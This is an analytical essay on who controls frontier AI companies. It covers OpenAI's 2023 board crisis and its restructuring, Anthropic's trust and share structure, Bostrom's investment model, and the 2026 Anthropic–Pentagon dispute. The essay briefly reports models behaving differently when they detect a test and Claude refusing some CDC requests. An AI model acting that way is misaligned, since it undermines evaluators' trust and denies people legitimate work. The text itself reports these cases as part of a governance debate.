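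In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later committed about $12 billion more, without a seat on the board. Formally, the directors could have shut the business down for the good of humanity without a vote by the investors.

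### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Few people disputed their legal power to do this.

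Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed in principle to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

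The directors had the power to remove Altman as chief executive, and he was out for four days, but they could not make engineers work for his successor. Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them applies especially to a company whose main assets are employees who can easily leave to work elsewhere. Microsoft, like the employees, had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its staff.

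The employees had to coordinate too, because an engineer who quit alone would have lost a job and changed nothing, while 700 quitting together would have left the board with almost no staff. A letter with a growing list of signatures let each of them see how many others were willing to leave, and Microsoft's offer made it much less risky to misjudge that. They also had money to lose, because a planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and the wish to protect that sale were both reasons to sign, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

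The board also made it hard for anyone to take its side. A constitution helps citizens resist a ruler because it sets limits that they can all see him break, but the directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed. They had not prepared Microsoft or found a lasting successor. A board that published strong evidence of danger might have kept more of its staff. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, so the episode never tested whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Toner and McCauley concluded from the episode, in *The Economist* in 2024, that companies cannot reliably govern themselves when they are under pressure to make a profit, and that governments have to regulate them.

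### The conditions of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had oversight of the plan because the nonprofit's assets were committed to a charitable purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion to a public benefit corporation that October.

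The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. In return for their consent, the attorneys general set conditions on safety. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' interests, which is much stricter than the usual balancing. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business.

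The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. If AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, the old structure would have sent most of the gains to the nonprofit. The new one gives it a fixed stake, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises sharply. At the $852 billion valuation given in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the nonprofit's 26 percent stake is worth about $220 billion. The nonprofit could do a lot of good with that money, but the stake also means that it gains financially from the growth of the company it is responsible for restraining.

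Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who is a nonvoting observer on the commercial board. Altman or someone acting for him still usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule him.

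The nonprofit already had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the right to appoint directors adds little by itself. The involvement of the attorneys general is the more important change. They own no shares, Microsoft can't hire them away from their duties, and they can go to court. Their conditions also specify an act, halting a release, that staff and outsiders would recognise.

### Musk's suit

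Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. He sought up to $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to the nonprofit, and asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Ruwitch (2026).

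Musk lost on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Because the claims failed on timing, the ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk was poorly placed to defend that purpose, since he ran a competing AI company, and emails that OpenAI had published showed him seeking control of a profit-making version in 2017. But a donor without those conflicts would face the same deadline, and supporters of a company that drifts from its mission over several years may never have one clear moment at which to sue.

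### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits.

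Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes a structure that separates ownership from control.

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote, between them | Yes |
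| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Through their share, the founders elect the other three and decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. If they all keep their pledge to give away 80 percent,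 they will own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

Most of the founders must agree to use this power. If they can't, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, which would let ordinary shareholders decide. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms, with a third of them elected each year, which slows any attempt by an outsider to take over the board. The founders' group excludes Ben Mann, though Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

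Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 the trust had four members, none of them a specialist in AI safety. The chair was Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the others were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Bernanke. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the filing at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks the trust looks suited more to general good governance than to AI safety.

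The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors, and it has not always used even that power fully. The trust was entitled to fill four board seats, a majority, but one fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break tied votes.

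The rules for changing the trust have long been its most disputed feature. In 2023, lawyers describing its design said that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the trustees went astray. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this clause because it weakens the trust's ability to check investors. The certificate of incorporation seemed more protective, because loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until filing it with the share-offering documents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

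Mowshowitz reads those documents as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. If that reading is right, Anthropic's rules include the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023. OpenAI's employees prevailed by threatening to join Microsoft, but Rijo notes that Anthropic's employees lose their voting shares if they go to a competitor, so they would lose their vote by carrying out a similar threat.

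### How much can a charter promise?

A chief executive who promises to put safety first can break that promise, and so can a successor. A charter makes a reversal harder because other people have to agree to the change. Anthropic's shareholders can't replace the board after a bad quarter, so its directors could delay a model without fearing removal. Gadinis recounts that the founders' letter in the filing says the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, at the cost of "substantial revenue". That is evidence of restraint, but it came from managers who already wanted it, not from trustees overruling them. Nobody yet knows whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, a question Sharma (2026) raises in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

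A promise helps with the race only if it changes what rivals expect. In the first version of the two developers' game, a company holds back when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A charter that tells directors to balance several interests barely changes that estimate, because directors can balance those interests and still race. They might even conclude that humanity is better off if the more careful company wins. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. If so, Anthropic's charter allows it to join an agreement to slow down but doesn't create one.

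The charter is also vague about the most important decision, whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring that decision to go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. On paper, OpenAI now has the more specific rule for stopping a release, while Anthropic's board is better protected from investors. Neither company has had to show in public that its arrangement works when its chief executive opposes the outcome.

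Outsiders also can't check whether a board took its mission seriously as easily as a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, because the evidence is mostly in private conversations. Gadinis thinks monitoring is Anthropic's weak point. The company warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them.

The barriers that keep out impatient investors also exclude the public. Trustees who pick their successors resemble what Robert Dahl called guardianship, and the founders got their power by starting the company. Frazier calls the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may protect the mission but does little to make the trust independent. A person in Lagos whose job or safety depends on these systems has no vote and no right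 to sue over how the directors balanced her interests.

An ordinary company would hardly be more democratic, because shareholders aren't elected either and their votes depend on their wealth. Trustees who have no money at stake and a duty to a public purpose seem an improvement. But by Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions, outsiders must be able to learn what such a body does and contest it. Publishing the trust agreement met part of this standard. The trust would meet more of it if it explained its appointments and disclosed when it had objected to something.

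### Bostrom's proposal to use the law we have

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model that builds on company law. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and the countries involved would reduce the risk that investors' property is confiscated. International agreements could be added where feasible. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more precisely something the status quo partly resembles, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He wanted to work it out in enough detail for people to compare it with a government crash programme or a new international body.

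The attraction is that the rules already work. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises the argument as being that property norms, unlike newly designed schemes, have been tested in practice. Courts, stock exchanges and tax offices expect one another to treat a share certificate as a claim on a company, and a new AI agency would have to build such expectations from scratch.

Shared ownership could also weaken the motive to race. In the second version of the two developers' game, a lone racer gets 5 and its rival gets 0, so racing beats the 4 that each gets from mutual restraint. If the owners of each company held a quarter of the other, the lone racer's owners would keep three-quarters of the 5, or 3.75, and the rival's owners would get 1.25. Racing alone would then be worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game without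 the need for a fine. This works only for gains that shares can transfer, which excludes a country's military advantage over its rival. Competition authorities might also object to rivals owning so much of each other.

Most people could buy very little. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before Anthropic's listing, dividing the company equally would give each of the world's 8 billion people about $190 worth of shares, but the buyers are mostly pension funds and people who are already well off. Those who own nothing would still bear the risk. Ownership also needn't bring influence, as is the case with Anthropic's ordinary shares. Bostrom's model therefore relies mainly on the host government's rules for safety, and investors who want a return may lobby to weaken those rules.

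The host country would most likely be the United States, and foreign shareholders would depend on its courts to protect them when the technology became most valuable. Property rights last because officials expect one another to uphold them, and officials who come to see an AI company as a military asset may stop upholding them.

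## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 the American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides have been in court since March. People arguing about the case often treated three questions as one: whether the Pentagon may refuse a supplier's terms, whether it may punish a supplier for insisting on them, and who should govern frontier AI.

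### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, most of it undisputed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets with no human involved.

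That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, continued to exchange drafts until early March.

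Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It said Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets on its own, an objection that could lapse as Claude improved. On surveillance, it argued that the law had fallen behind, and it wanted a limit that Congress had not enacted. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

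Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

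On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic much of its computing power, are defence contractors, so Hegseth's ban could have closed Anthropic if everyone had obeyed it literally. The same evening OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

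The official letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. That morning Michael had written to him about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Refusing a supplier's terms

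Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may switch to another supplier. The judge who later ruled for Anthropic said that it may, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military make the change. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned Anthropic down too. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to his Starlink satellites while reserving the right to cut it off in any war that Congress has not authorised. An army can't rely on a communications network that its supplier may switch off during a battle, even if the supplier's condition sounds reasonable.

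Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, gives another good reason to refuse such terms. Words like "autonomous" and "defensive" need interpreting, and whoever interprets them is making military policy. For example, the US Navy has long had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a human command, and lawyers could dispute whether a ban on autonomous weapons covers them. Luckey thinks elected leaders, not corporate executives, should settle such questions. He has a financial interest, since Anduril sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

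Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that military contracts are full of restrictions. A telecommunications company may bar the use of its service in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Ball sees a difference between saying that a jet isn't certified above some altitude and forbidding the air force to fly it there. Anthropic's limit on weapons resembles the certification because it rests on what Claude can do reliably, while its limit on surveillance is closer to the ban. Ball thinks the military probably should not accept terms like the ban, but he notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations did, so they can't have been a gross departure from normal practice.

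The limits also gave Anthropic less control than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. Once Claude is running on a classified network, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, change it or turn it off. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic therefore had no way of its own to detect a breach of the two limits, much as the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But Michael says that in talks in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could phone the company for permission to make an exception. An officer facing an attack would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

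Claude's training also gives it restrictions that stay in the model wherever it runs. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Tests before deployment can find many such refusals, but no one can test every situation that might arise in a war. This is a drawback in a military tool, and Claude's competitors share it. Government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

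### Two laws and two courts

Besides taking its business elsewhere, the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each relying on a different law. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
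| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
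| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws let the Pentagon bar a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts, provided the secretary first determines in writing that less intrusive measures would not be enough. Neither authorises the secretary to forbid contractors from doing any business with that supplier. Government lawyers admitted in San Francisco that this part of Hegseth's announcement had no legal basis.

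Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, ruled that Section 3252 concerns covert attacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product, and not a company's open refusal of a contract term. The government's reasons came almost entirely from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Lin wrote that the only remaining reason was officials' distrust of a company that had argued with them and criticised them in the press.

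She held that this was retaliation for protected speech, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the charge before the label took effect. She also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). Her ruling did not cover the designation under Section 4713, so he was not necessarily defying it.

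The D.C. Circuit took a different view of that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and that prompt notice with a chance to object afterwards was fair enough.

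The operation was probably the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The news site Semafor reported that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a defence software company through which the military used Claude. The executive took the conversation as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting. Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon this before the designation.

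The two laws' different wording explains part of the split between the courts. A law about "any person" can cover a supplier who is not an enemy. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which went far beyond military purchasing. But both laws begin their lists with sabotage and malice, which suggests that "manipulate" also means something underhand. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, so a judge could find either motive in it.

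Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. At the hearing in May she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The exclusion remains in force in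 the meantime.

### What the punishment teaches other companies

The best defence of the Pentagon is that it can't make plans that depend on a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But this uncertainty is mainly a reason to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon also worried that Claude would return in other contractors' products under the same terms. Ball suggests that the Pentagon could have advised contractors not to accept such terms, or written a procurement rule requiring subcontractors to waive them. Either step would have kept Claude's restrictions out of classified work without treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

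Ball objects mainly on grounds of property and contract. He reads the government's message as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business." By the same reasoning, he says, the military could demand everyone's search records from Google and designate the company if it declined to sell them. He overstates this when he concludes that private property no longer exists. American governments have long been able to take property for public use if they pay for it, and the Defense Production Act already lets them push their orders to the front of the queue. But those powers come with compensation or limits set by Congress, and a company that refuses an ordinary contract normally loses only the contract.

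When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI in wartime (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). This comparison leaves out the effect on other government contractors. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might get them excluded.

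A penalty of this kind can undermine restraint among rival developers. In the two developers' game, a fine on the company that raced made holding back worthwhile. Suppose that in the first version of the game the government instead takes 1 from any company that holds back. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is now worth 4p − 1 and racing is still worth 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than 1, which is impossible, so even a company certain that its rival will hold back gains nothing by doing the same. Anthropic's limits concerned what customers did with Claude, not how fast the company developed it, but other executives could easily conclude that restraint is penalized, because the Pentagon punished one developer and reached a deal with its main rival on the same day.

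Others came to Anthropic's defence, much as Weingast's citizens must to check a ruler who singles one of them out. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported the company, including briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer submitted the only outside brief supporting the government.

### If a private company built nuclear weapons

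In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the dispute was about much more than a contract.

1. A rule is empty unless someone has the power to enforce it. International law, in his view, is "fake" for this reason.
2. AI may become as important to military power as nuclear weapons. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
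3. A company that controls such a technology and sets terms for the military is building a power base outside the state.
4. No state tolerates an independent power base.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic must leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He argues that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. He doesn't want that to happen to Anthropic, and he accepts that today's models are nowhere near as powerful as the American military.

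The economics blogger Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that a state must have a monopoly on force. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* points out that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon, because a private force that could defeat the army would leave the government unable to make or enforce laws. People in the industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so Smith argues that a company demanding full control over it is asking to own a weapon of that power. If Anthropic alone built a superintelligent system that obeyed its owners, he writes, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted the title. Smith calls Amodei a friend and dislikes how Hegseth behaved, so he isn't arguing out of loyalty to the administration.

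Both arguments are predictions about how states behave, and behavior can be predictable without being justified. A shopkeeper may be wise to pay a gangster who will otherwise burn down the shop, but the gangster has no right to the money. Thompson blurs this distinction when he writes that "might still makes right." If he means only that Anthropic should have expected retaliation, he may be correct, but judges and voters still have to decide whether the retaliation was lawful and whether they want more of it.

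The prediction also fits this case poorly. A government that feared private armies would have tried to restrain every leading developer, and would probably have asked Congress for new powers. The Trump administration instead signed a classified agreement with OpenAI, and Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the formal determination against it. By April several agencies were using or preparing to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The theory may describe some future confrontation, but a quarrel about contract terms and politics seems a better explanation of this one.

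Thompson's first premise is too strong. No world police force enforces the norm against using nuclear weapons, yet fear of other people's reactions helped to restrain Eisenhower and Nixon. A government's own force also depends on people who accept its offices and laws, as Hume argued about the sultan and his guards. Hegseth's order to boycott Anthropic shows this dependence. The order did harm, because some law firms warned their clients to reconsider their dealings with the company, but it had no statute behind it, his own department's lawyers would not defend it, and Lin blocked it. Even if her ruling counted only because federal marshals would enforce it if necessary, those marshals work for the president and would be enforcing it against his own defence secretary. If they did so, it would be because they recognised the court's authority and expected their colleagues to recognise it too.

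Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight* argues that the administration wants to command from the top but relies on AI companies to carry out its planned changes to the public sector. The administration therefore has a motive to discipline the companies, but also a reason to be careful about it.

Patel disputes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He says AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed every part of the economy, than a bomb, which does one thing. Industry also produced aerial bombing, poison gas and the nuclear bomb, and free countries responded by restricting those weapons rather than giving the government control of every factory. He adds that the government can buy from several competing developers, so it has little need to override the property rights of one. Patel agrees that a company should not stay in private hands if it gained an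 insurmountable lead over the others and could build robot armies.

Patel and Smith therefore disagree largely about how many companies will have the most powerful systems. Smith takes little comfort in competition because he thinks a handful of companies with superintelligent systems would rule like warlords. Patel expects competitors to match today's best models within about a year. If he is right, the government has less reason to seize any one company, but a company's refusal also achieves less because the Pentagon can soon get a similar model from another company.

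### Nationalisation

Several people have suggested that the government will end up owning AI companies. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warned that the government would nationalise the industry's technology if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it was "an insane proposition" to let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compared it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

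In a sense, the United States nationalised nuclear technology in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave a government commission ownership of the material for bombs and the plants that made it. But the government had already paid for nearly all of this work, so there was little private industry to take over. AI companies, by contrast, have shareholders, foreign customers and products that millions of people use every day.

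A president would probably need Congress to nationalise AI companies. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back because no law authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, and Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion before its listing, 7,500 times the maximum value of the contract that started the dispute. The government could seize a company's computers and models, but it could not make the engineers stay, just as OpenAI's directors could not in 2023.

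The Defense Production Act could give the government some of the same control more cheaply. But no court has settled whether a president can use it to strike out a company's terms of sale or make its engineers retrain a model.

Government ownership of the best models would end disputes between the Pentagon and its suppliers, but Patel doubts that it would make anyone safer. He thinks nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, and that the weaknesses of private companies don't make the White House or the Pentagon a better choice. Government ownership would also leave no supplier able to refuse the government's requests.

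Patel is also suspicious of regulation, which Anthropic has long supported, because a hostile administration could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" to cover almost anything, including a model that refuses to help with surveillance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a public authority to penalize companies that race. Patel admits that some regulation may be needed to stop safer companies from losing out to careless ones, and that he doesn't know how to design it so that nobody can abuse it. The two court rulings suggest that a law's wording makes some difference. Lin could hold the Pentagon to the word "adversary" in Section 3252, while the broader wording of Section 4713 gave the D.C. Circuit less basis for constraining it.

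### What elected control requires

Luckey asked, "Do you believe in democracy?" In a democracy voters choose the leaders who decide how the military fights, but that doesn't oblige every citizen to work on whatever those leaders propose. An engineer who turns down a job at a weapons laboratory hasn't overruled an election, and a company that declines a contract is in much the same position. Luckey's argument is stronger when the government has no other supplier. Until OpenAI signed its agreement, Claude was the only advanced language model cleared for classified work, so Anthropic's terms could in practice limit what the military did.

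Anthropic's managers set its limits, so the company can't claim that voters authorised them. The trust that elects most of its directors isn't accountable to voters either. The managers can claim to know better than the Pentagon how Claude fails, which supports the limit on weapons but does little to justify the one on surveillance.

The Pentagon's alternative, that the law should be the only limit, has a weakness too, because the executive branch often decides in secret what the law permits. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans. It relied on a law that allowed the collection of records "relevant" to an investigation, arguing that some of them might prove relevant later. The case illustrates Ball's warning against assuming that control by the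 government is the same as control by the people.

Until now, the main protection against mass surveillance has been that nobody could watch all the footage. Patel estimates that AI could monitor the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for a little over $30 billion a year. A model would look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or about 315 trillion frames a year, at 1,000 tokens (the units of text or image data that models process) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost down to about $300 million in two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the footage from millions of separate owners, but he is probably right that money will not be an obstacle for long.

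Fully autonomous weapons would remove another informal protection, soldiers' ability to refuse. Patel cites Petrov and the East German border guards who did not fire on the crowds in 1989. Machines could be trained to refuse on moral grounds, but somebody has to choose their values, and at present the companies that train the models do. Patel would rather have several companies offer models with different values than let the government prescribe one set. That might work for ordinary customers, but a defence department free to choose would presumably pick the most obedient model.

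Polling gives Anthropic some support. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that AI companies should be allowed to restrict how the military uses their tools as to say that the military should use them however it wants. So most people did not seem to regard such limits as undemocratic. Their answers may partly reflect their opinion of this administration, and they don't show that people would trust companies to set the limits permanently. Public opinion is also an uncertain safeguard, as the Iran survey showed.

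Thompson, Ball and Patel all think Congress should set the limits on AI surveillance. Ball adds that people who want something done soon no longer wait for a law, which helps explain why Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. Patel hopes for laws and also a norm like the one against using nuclear weapons. But breaches of a surveillance norm would be harder to spot than a nuclear explosion, because an agency can search records inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing, and it would surely not call the programme mass surveillance. Americans learned that the government was collecting their phone records only because Snowden broke the law to tell them.

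## The White House AI pledge of 2026 and the European Union's AI Act

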